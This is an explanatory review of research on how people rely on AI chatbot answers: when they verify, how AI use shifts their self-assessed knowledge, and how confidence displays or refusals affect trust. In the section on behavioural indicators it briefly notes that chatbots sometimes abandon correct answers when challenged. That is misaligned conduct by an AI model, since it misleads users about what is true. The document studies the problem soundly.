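Following a system that is usually right looks like good judgement, even if it occasionally leads to a mistake. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their data support this more than the term "surrender" does. Even with an assistant that was wrong half the time, people in the first experiment averaged about 51% correct across the two kinds of trial, compared with 46% for those without it. Participants also had no reason to expect such a bad assistant, because nobody had told them it was rigged.

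It is possible to work out when their doubts would have paid off. Let $p$ be the proportion of the assistant's answers that are right, $h$ the proportion of right answers that a person accepts, and $r$ the proportion of wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. Someone who accepts everything is correct with probability $p$. Someone who accepts selectively is correct with probability $ph + (1-p)r$, which is higher only if

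$$(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-h)$$

In the first experiment, $1-h$ was 0.073 and $r$ was at most 0.202. At those rates, selective acceptance is more accurate than accepting everything only if the assistant is right less than about 73% of the time. For participants who received pay and feedback, the threshold rises to about 84%. Current chatbots get puzzles like these right far more often than that, so a person who was no better than the participants at choosing which answers to doubt would be more accurate if they accepted everything.

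This argument supports accepting an answer over replacing it with one's own guess, but not over checking it, which is quick for this kind of problem. Adding the price of the bat to the price of the ball takes a moment and shows whether the answer is right, whatever the system's reputation. Checking a date takes longer, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely and how serious an error would be. The argument also can't justify deferring to the system on a question unlike those on which it earned its reputation.

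Shaw and Nave see the third experiment as evidence that people weren't simply relying on a belief that the assistant was accurate. If they had been, feedback should have weakened their reliance. It did, but people in the feedback condition still followed 58% of the wrong answers. This evidence is fairly weak because each person had the assistant for only six problems, it was wrong on about three of them, and many people didn't consult it every time. Someone who started out believing ChatGPT is good at arithmetic would have had little chance to change their mind.

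### What people say makes them check

Outside experiments, people can look an answer up instead of choosing between the AI's answer and their own. In an online survey of mostly open-ended questions, reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they decide. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

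Many of the selective checkers decided what to check based on their impression of the answer. One checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". A quarter of the participants mentioned the consequences of a mistake. They would check something for a university essay but not a piece of trivia. One person was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical.

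People may check an answer because it seems illogical or because they know little about the subject, and these two reasons can lead to opposite decisions about the same answer. A reader who checks only answers that seem strange will miss errors on unfamiliar subjects, because those errors conflict with nothing the reader knows. Someone who checks because they know little about the subject will cover those cases. Checking based on the stakes directs effort to the answers where an unnoticed error would do the most harm, though it doesn't help people guess which answers are wrong.

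People may not describe their own habits reliably. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. Others lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of an AI error. One wrote that they had already had many texts summarised and now wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT.

### What counts as a check

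In the summer of 2023, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 people use both Google and Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that cited web pages, and then interviewed them (*When the source is a bot*, 2026). The participants had to advise a friend on everyday scientific questions, such as whether to buy an expensive juice-based "detox" kit.

With both systems, most people judged the content by whether it seemed plausible or fitted what they knew (27 of 30 with Bing Chat and 25 with Google), but they used sources differently. With Google, everyone consulted at least three sources, and 23 people went to official ones such as health providers, even when these weren't at the top of the results. With Bing Chat, half the participants clicked on the pages it cited, mainly to see whether it had summarised them accurately.

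This kind of check can catch a misquotation, but not a one-sided choice of sources. If a chatbot faithfully summarises three pages that all favour the detox kit, a reader who opens all three will find that the summary matches them. To find out whether independent sources agree, the reader would need to search independently of the chatbot.

Twelve people judged Bing Chat by the kind of sources it named. One distrusted it because "it selects poor sources for me". *Who says that's true?*, the researchers' summary, reports that many were satisfied if they recognised a website's name or simply felt that the machine was likely to be right. A well-known name is some evidence of a site's quality, but it doesn't confirm that the page supports the claim. All the participants asked the chatbot at least two questions about the topic, but none asked about its sources' expertise or why it had chosen them.

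Sixteen of the 30 participants also searched in ways that favoured what they already believed, on both Google and Bing Chat. One, who disapproved of all disposable tableware, read about the advantages of bamboo, then searched Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages" and later asked Bing Chat the same thing. These participants had looked further, but a search for disadvantages will usually find some.

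The study is small, and people may check more carefully when a researcher is watching. Chatbots have also changed a lot since 2023. The study is more useful for identifying kinds of checking than for estimating how common each kind is.

### Checking as a habit

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which web pages people visited, rather than asking them to report it. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing an answer to each from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The chatbot was right on three. Participants could use any other source, including a search button on the page.

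The results can be compared with what people said, both here and in Ryser and colleagues' survey:

| | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they verify (Ryser and colleagues) | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Described their checking in their own words (Yazan and colleagues) | 17% | 58% | 26% did not mention it |
| Visited websites other than AI tools (Yazan and colleagues) | 41% | 27% | 32% |

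In Yazan and colleagues' study, more than half of participants said they checked answers selectively, and most said intuition prompted them to check, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But nearly three quarters either visited an ordinary website for every question or never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sites. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited them.

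Selective checkers may still have described themselves accurately. Every question was worth 10 pence, so someone who checks according to the stakes had no reason to treat one question differently from another. Some people may also have checked selectively with other AI tools, which the last row leaves out. And the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer was plausible, so gut instinct was little help in spotting it.

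After each question, people also rated how difficult it was for the chatbot. Those who rated a question as harder were much less likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in this rating would lower a 70% chance of agreeing to about 33% for a right answer and 26% for a wrong one. Doubting the chatbot therefore helped people avoid some errors but also led them to reject many correct answers, and overall it was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

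However, the direction of cause is uncertain, because people rated the difficulty after choosing their answer. Someone who found a website contradicting the chatbot might have rejected its answer first and then concluded that the question was hard for it. Asking for the rating before anyone searched would show whether the doubt came first.

By contrast, people who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. A cheerful, emoji-filled style also made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, although almost nobody mentioned it as a reason.

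Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly credit the elephants. For each question, the researchers had given the chatbot the most common misleading answer they found in search results. A person who searched could easily find the same error and take it as confirmation. Checking should work better on questions where most websites are right.

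People who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher. But they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason for their higher scores.

### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people scroll, click and type. They had 77 people do three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4: rank items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. They measured overreliance in the ranking task by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it, and in the other two tasks by how many of the planted errors remained in the finished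 work.

The researchers divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Several patterns were associated with high overreliance. When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. When ranking items, they returned to the chatbot before each decision. When summarising, they scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted in a long passage. People who relied less on the chatbot often read the task carefully first, and they made small corrections to what they pasted. One said they already had an idea of what to write and adapted the chatbot's text to fit it.

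The measure itself partly produces some of these links. The planted errors were in the chatbot's text, so anyone who pasted all of it unedited would keep every error, whatever they thought of the text. The researchers also told people to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task, which encouraged quick copying. The patterns may help software recognise when someone is using an answer without reading it, but they do little to explain why.

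The fifth pattern shows more about how a feeling leads to action. In the ranking task, some people paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a follow-up question to the chatbot. They had noticed that something might be wrong. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to an assistant that had recommended matches for survival there. Yet these people relied heavily on the chatbot's answers. One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me".

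Liu and colleagues interpret this as monitoring without control, since people sensed a problem but didn't look for outside evidence. They did act on their doubt, though, by raising it with the system itself, which the researchers had instructed to defend its errors with plausible reasons. Yazan and colleagues found a similar preference among people with high trust in chatbots, who were more likely to send the chatbot further messages and less likely to open other websites. The pattern in Liu and colleagues' study comes from only nine people, and an ordinary chatbot might have admitted its mistake when challenged. But chatbots sometimes also abandon correct answers when challenged, so a user who asks "are you sure?" can't treat either a firm reply or a changed answer as proof of whether the first answer was correct.

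## How AI use changes people's estimates of their own knowledge

Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a chatbot's answer about it. If using a chatbot also makes people feel they know more, they could become more likely to accept its answers without getting better at spotting wrong ones. Psychologists were studying such inflated estimates of one's own knowledge well before chatbots existed.

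### Zips, toilets and search engines

In a 2002 study, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday things such as zips and flush toilets work, then to write a step-by-step explanation and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, since many people found they couldn't explain what they thought they understood. This tendency to overestimate one's understanding is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who has used a zip for years knows what it does and can easily mistake that for knowing how the teeth lock together.

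In 2015 Fisher and colleagues found that searching the internet can also inflate people's ratings of their own knowledge. Participants who had looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain answers to questions on unrelated topics than participants who had not, although their searches had taught them nothing about those topics. One interpretation is that people mistake information they can look up for information they know. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) cites two later studies of internet use with similar findings.

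Search engine users still have to choose a page and find the explanation in it, while a chatbot gives them one directly. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 young adults, mostly students, learn an academic concept with one of four AI assistants. Those who used a standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but their written answers averaged only 1.90 out of 3. Those whose assistant had them explain the concept themselves rated their understanding lower (4.32) and scored higher (2.36), though the difference in scores was not statistically reliable. All four groups used AI, so the study can't show whether a chatbot inflates people's sense of understanding more than a textbook would.

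### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

The best-known experiments on self-assessment with AI used the same kind of law-school admission problems as *Explaining Too Much*. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people in the United States were given 20 of these problems, each with a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside it. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and could copy the whole problem into the chat with a button. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right using the AI.

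People using ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average but thought they had got 16.5, and nobody scored above 16. ChatGPT still seems to have helped, because 3,543 people who solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. GPT-4o working alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people who used it.

Participants also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

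Many participants did little reasoning of their own. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement about the study from the research institute HIIT, adds that most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The researchers collected 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempts at a problem, or about 2.4 each, so if both accounts are right, a minority must have sent a great many.

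The overestimate seems more reasonable given what participants believed about the AI. Afterwards, they guessed on average that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems. (That average is a little too high, because the spread of the guesses implies that some people entered numbers above 20.) Someone who copies most answers from a system they believe gets nearly 18 right can sensibly estimate their joint score at 16 or 17. Participants may therefore have misjudged the AI's ability much more than their own. The error also depends on the model, since the same estimate would have been too low with a system that solved 19 of the 20.

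### What the second experiment changes

The first experiment did not include a group working without AI. Its participants were compared with 3,543 people from a different study, done at a different time, who were asked about their score in slightly different words. Any of these differences could have affected how they judged themselves.

Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 452 people, some of whom used ChatGPT. They also promised a bonus for estimating scores accurately, in case the first participants hadn't bothered to think about their estimates.

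| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Scores still rose with AI, by 3.6 points. But people without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it, and were no better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants' estimates went up with ChatGPT by about as much as their scores did, so this experiment doesn't support the claim in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment.

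Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the bias in people's self-assessments. In the first experiment, the bias was about twice as large with AI (0.45) as in the historical group, which did not use AI (0.23). In the second, it was 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without, which is not a reliable difference. They attribute the different results mainly to the smaller sample in the second experiment. That explanation is hard to accept because the 95% intervals for the two groups without AI are far apart (0.21 to 0.25 and 0.58 to 0.95). The historical group seems to have been less prone to overestimation than the people recruited later, which is a problem for using it as a comparison group.

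The second comparison has a weakness too. Each group started with 250 people, but the researchers excluded 43 from the group without AI and only five from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush may judge themselves differently, so the remaining groups may differ in more than AI use.

People using ChatGPT gave fewer wrong answers, but it made them about ten points more confident in the wrong answers they did give. Access to an assistant similarly raised confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

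### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In 1999 the psychologists Kruger and Dunning reported that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their performance the most, while the best performers tend to underestimate theirs. They argued that recognising a good answer takes much the same skill as producing one. But part of this Dunning-Kruger effect can arise by chance. Someone who has bad luck on a test ends up among the low scorers, and their estimate looks too high because it doesn't reflect the bad luck.

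According to Fernandes and colleagues, the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. The averages from the first experiment look different:

| Participants ranked by score | Number | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
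|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second group | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third group | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest group | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest scorers still overestimated themselves the most, and the difference between the lowest and highest groups was statistically significant. What disappeared was something more specific in the statistical model, which treats a person's estimate as

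$$\text{estimated share correct} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's skill, scaled so that the share they can be expected to get right is $\Phi(\theta)$, the proportion of a standard normal curve below $\theta$. The bias $b$ shifts everyone's estimate upwards. The noise $\sigma$ reflects how little people know about their own skill. When $\sigma$ is above 1, it pulls all estimates closer together, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than they would from the bias alone. Fernandes and colleagues count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if $b$ is above 0 and $\sigma$ is above 1.

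Without AI, $\sigma$ was 1.78 in the first experiment and 1.53 in the second, both clearly above 1. With AI, it was 1.01 and 1.13, and neither value could be distinguished from 1. Based on the second experiment's figures, someone without AI who got 5 of the 20 questions right would overestimate their score by about 5.4 points, and someone who got 15 right would overestimate it by about 1.5. With AI, the overestimates would be about 4.7 and 2.5, so the gap between the two would be smaller but would not disappear.

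The pattern can flatten without weak reasoners becoming better judges of themselves. When people copy most of their answers from the same system, their scores cluster together and depend less on their own skill, which leaves smaller differences in skill for the pattern to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may have made participants equally skilled but still unaware of how well they had done.

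### Does knowing about AI help?

In both experiments, people who used ChatGPT filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. They didn't score any better, and in the second experiment they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

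Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, made the stronger claim in HIIT's statement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimates, and the questionnaire asked people to rate themselves. Someone inclined to rate themselves highly will do so on both the questionnaire and the score estimate, whatever they know about AI. A test of what people know about language models, including where the models tend to fail, might give a different result.

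### Confidence before and after taking advice

Fernandes and colleagues asked for an overall estimate only before and after the whole set of problems. Colombatto and colleagues studied how a single piece of advice affects confidence by having people plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. GPT-4 had written the advice in advance, so everyone saw the same text.

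In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. They asked to see it for 81% of the events, and were more likely to do so when they doubted themselves or had high confidence in the AI. Afterwards, self-confidence rose more among people who declined the advice, while confidence in the AI rose more among those who asked for it. Because people chose whether to see the advice, it may not have caused these changes.

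The second experiment assigned 300 people at random to plan the two middle events with or without advice. Seeing the advice raised their confidence in the AI. On average, it made no difference to their self-confidence (p = .999), although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it raised it. The advice only weakened the link between people's self-confidence before and after the task, and this effect barely reached statistical significance (p = .042). It appears to have moved people slightly towards the average. In the fitted model, people who began one standard deviation below average in self-confidence ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, while those who began one standard deviation above ended about 0.11 lower.

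The effect also did not last. Everyone planned the fourth event alone, and those who had seen advice for the previous two were no more confident in themselves than the others.

The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the advice for each event. The plans of people who saw the advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people planning alone. But they included only 17.9% of the removed steps, while people planning alone included 24.7%. Some would probably have thought of a missing step if they hadn't been given a plan that looked finished.

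Other research suggests that AI use can have a lasting effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a 2025 experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, *As Confidence Aligns*, in which people made decisions with an AI that expressed its confidence. Their confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

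This doesn't necessarily conflict with the event-planning result, because the planning advice came without a confidence rating for participants to follow. While an AI is helping, people can also reasonably adjust their confidence towards the AI's, provided it is more confident when it is right. Once they are working alone, their answers no longer depend on the AI, so confidence picked up from it is a poor guide to whether they are right.

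AI support can make people either overconfident or underconfident. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support, and their confidence matched their accuracy best when they had no support. They were overconfident when they handed over the judgement and underconfident when they handed over both memory and judgement.

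### Predicting a test without AI

None of these experiments directly tested whether people who have worked with AI can predict how well they will do without it. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a September 2026 paper, tested this with 704 people in the United Kingdom. They practised ten fraction problems, predicted how many of six similar problems they would solve on a final test, and then took the test without AI. One group practised alone. The other four groups had an AI assistant that offered guidance and gave the complete answer only if asked. Of these four, one received feedback on how they used the assistant, one earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help, one had both, and one had neither.

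| Practice condition | Test score out of 6 | Predicted score | Underestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI and feedback | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI and reduced points | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI, feedback and reduced points | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Every group did better than it had predicted. The five groups did not differ reliably in their prediction errors (p = .219) or in people's ability to tell their right test answers from their wrong ones, which was above chance in every group. The AUCs, which measure this ability, exclude everyone who got all or none of the six questions right.

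This is evidence against the idea that AI use always inflates people's view of their own skill, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. People who practised with AI alone predicted slightly higher scores than those who practised without it, but got slightly lower ones. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the difference between the two groups' prediction errors at 0.40 of a question, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.78. This result needs caution because the comparison was picked after the fact as the largest gap between any two groups. Still, it suggests that a study designed to compare just these groups might find some inflation.

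The experiment also gave people unusually good conditions for judging their own knowledge. They saw the correct solution after every practice problem, and those with an assistant knew they would take the test without it. Many used the assistant sparingly. In the AI-only group, 31% never used it, and only 39% ever asked for a complete answer.

### Feedback on how people use the assistant

The metacognitive feedback in this experiment was about how people worked, not whether their answers were right. After each practice problem, a language model wrote a short note describing what the person had asked the assistant to do, explaining what this meant for their practice, and suggesting something to notice about their own understanding. The note gave no advice on how much help to ask for next time.

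Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the complete answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the final test by about half (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). With feedback, the share of problems for which people asked for the complete answer was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share of test questions they got right was about 5 points higher. Both effects passed one-sided tests planned in advance, but the intervals include very small effects. Deducting points for extra help had no reliable effect on either outcome.

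About as many people used the assistant when they also got feedback as when they had the assistant alone, and about as many asked it for at least one complete answer. Feedback seems mainly to have made people less likely to keep asking for complete answers. After asking for one, they also asked for the next one in 70% of cases without feedback and 56% with it.

Feedback changed what people did, but it did not detectably improve their predictions of their test scores or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is also unclear whether practising with AI and feedback was better than practising without AI, since the two groups' test scores were almost the same (67% and 65%).

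### Joint results and unaided skill

People overestimated their scores by almost four points out of 20 in Fernandes and colleagues' study and underestimated them by about half a point out of six in *Designing Against Deskilling*. These results can both be true partly because the studies asked for different estimates. Fernandes and colleagues asked how well people had done with the AI, while *Designing Against Deskilling* asked how well they would do without it. Someone who copied most of their answers from the AI can expect a high score with its help and still know that they would struggle alone.

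The first law-school experiment offers some support for this, because it asked people about both. Before they started, participants thought they would solve 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI, and they gave the same estimate after working through all of them with ChatGPT. Their estimate of the joint score rose from 16.0 to 16.5, and their estimate of what ChatGPT could do alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7. So the experience improved their opinion of the AI but not of themselves. Their estimate of their unaided score was probably too high even before they used ChatGPT, since people without AI averaged between 9 and 10.

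Even so, the difference between joint results and unaided skill can't be the whole explanation. The groups without AI had no joint result to judge, yet they too overestimated their scores on the law-school problems (by 3.9 points out of 20) and underestimated them on the fractions (by 0.9 out of six). The tasks must account for much of the difference. A law-school problem offers several plausible answers, and nobody told participants which one was right. In the fractions study, people had just seen the solutions to ten similar problems and knew how many they had got wrong.

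After using AI, people can also misjudge how well they would do without it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students who practised mathematics over a school term. Students with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on later tests without the tutor. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, these students didn't realise that their performance had declined. In most of their conversations with the tutor, they asked for a solution at least once, whereas most people in the fractions study never did.

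In this respect, people who use a chatbot to look things up are more like Bastani's students. They get the complete answer by default and seldom find out later what they could have answered alone. Repetition may make this worse, because people who have just read a fact sometimes feel that they already knew it. Someone who has spent a year asking a chatbot about tax may have learned a lot or very little, and they have little evidence of which until they have to answer a question without it or happen to notice one of its mistakes.

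## Ways to improve the judgement, and how well they work

People who use a chatbot to look things up seldom learn which of its answers were wrong, so practice alone does little to improve their judgement. Researchers have tried giving users better cues about reliability, making them think before they accept an answer, and warning them about errors.

A remedy can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. Suppose people accept 90% of a system's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and a remedy lowers both figures by 20 points. They now accept fewer wrong answers but are no better at telling which ones are wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time, they also reject 19 more right answers for each additional wrong one they reject. Judging a remedy therefore requires the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, and several of the studies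 below report only one of them clearly.

### Doubt about an answer, a word or a step

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and some may be less reliable than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. Its 192 participants, all in the United States and none in medical jobs, saw eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of them right and four wrong.

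One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw the answers with words in darker red the lower the probability the model had given them. The last group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

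| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.66 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.61 |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 0.66 |
| Diagram of claims | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.65 |

The AUCs are calculated from the acceptance rates, using the same method as for Shaw and Nave's experiments. None of the displays reliably changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, or how many questions they got right. Shading single words raised trust, making people accept about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. The bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

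People who saw the diagram also clicked on links and searched the web less than people who were shown no uncertainty information, although the paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a check. It would be a poor substitute for looking at other sources, because it came from the same model as the answer.

Shading words by their probability can mislead users because the probability reflects how predictable a word is in its context, not whether the claim is true. The shading can make a correct but rare drug name look doubtful and a popular misconception look reliable.

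The displays may also have held little information about which answers were right. The researchers balanced the questions for correctness and for level of uncertainty. If this means that high uncertainty was as common for right answers as for wrong ones, the displays could not have helped anyone tell them apart. The researchers also left the model's overconfidence uncorrected, because they wanted to test the kind of signal that current systems could offer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing people a good signal.

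### What does "85% confident" mean?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested simpler indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

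Some people saw a label or bubble stating high or low confidence, and others saw a confidence figure of 85% or 30%. Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence, and a control group saw only the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The same groups rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary confidence marking therefore affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. It had much the same effect on right and wrong answers, so it did not help people tell them apart.

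Even a perfect indicator might have achieved little here. The difference between right and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. By a rough calculation, if every right answer had come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, and the two effects had added up, the AUC would have been about 0.59. But people saw only one answer from an unfamiliar system and had no reason to think its confidence meant much. Someone who used an accurate indicator for months might learn to give it more weight.

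Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't have to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

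These readings call for different actions. If 85% is the chance that the answer is right, the answer may contain no errors. If it is the share of correct claims, an answer with seven claims probably contains one error, and the reader should look for it. If it measures agreement with a source, the reader still has to judge whether the source is good. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but it would help if developers who display a percentage stated what it measures.

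### How much a confidence score can add

Even users who interpret a confidence score perfectly can gain only a limited amount from it. Li and Steyvers calculated the limit for a person who can either follow an AI's answer or give their own. Let $\theta$ be the proportion of the AI's answers that are right and $c$ the person's chance of being right alone. Let $d$ be the difference between the AI's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The AUC of the AI's confidence is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

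The ideal user follows the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own. This sets a cut-off, below which the user ignores the AI. The share of right AI answers below the cut-off is $\Phi(r)$ and the share of wrong ones is $\Phi(r+d)$, where

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The accuracy of the pair is

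$$\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)] + c\,[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]$$

The first term counts the correct AI answers that the user follows, and the second counts the questions that the user answers correctly alone.

Take 100 questions, an AI that gets 80 right and a person who would get 70 right. With an AUC of 0.9, about 9.1 of the AI's right answers and 14.6 of its wrong ones fall below the cut-off. The person answers these 23.7 questions alone and gets 16.6 right. Adding the 70.9 right answers accepted from the AI gives 87.5. The same calculation for other cases gives:

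| AUC of the AI's confidence | Person 70% right alone | Person 50% right alone | Person 20% right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.75 | 82.9% | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% |

The older models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. At that level, the score adds about three points for someone who knows the subject well and almost nothing for someone who doesn't. Even perfect scores help someone without that knowledge only a little, because they may know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to correct it.

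These figures are probably optimistic. The calculation assumes that the person does as well on questions where the AI is unsure as on the rest. In practice, the same questions are often hard for both.

Real users can come fairly close to the ideal when they get feedback. In Li and Steyvers' dot-counting experiment, the AIs were right 66% of the time and had AUCs of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. For these AIs, the formula gives about 71%, 75% and 82%, and participants reached 69%, 73% and 78%. An ideal user could have done somewhat better than the formula's figures by also taking into account how their own confidence varied.

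Users do better if they can look up the doubtful answers. In the worked example, someone who checked those 23.7 questions and always found the right answer would end with 94.6 right out of 100, however little they knew beforehand. A confidence score is therefore most useful for choosing what to check, so it is more worrying that people who saw the diagram of claims searched less.

### Declining to answer

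A system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Users might take this as a sign of care and trust the remaining answers more. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 US adults, who each saw responses to 18 general questions. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some refusals included a reason, such as conflicting information.

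Refusals did not make the other answers seem more accurate, or make the system seem more confident in them. People rated right answers about 0.8 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale, and this gap did not differ reliably between groups. So there was no sign that refusals helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or made them more suspicious of right answers. The researchers did not measure whether people would have acted on the answers, so rates of overreliance or underreliance can't be calculated from the study.

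Participants were right not to trust the system more. In every group, half of the answers they received were false, because the researchers had chosen which questions it would refuse without regard to what it knew. If a system declined mainly when it would otherwise guess, more trust would be justified, and users who didn't notice this might check its answers more than they need to.

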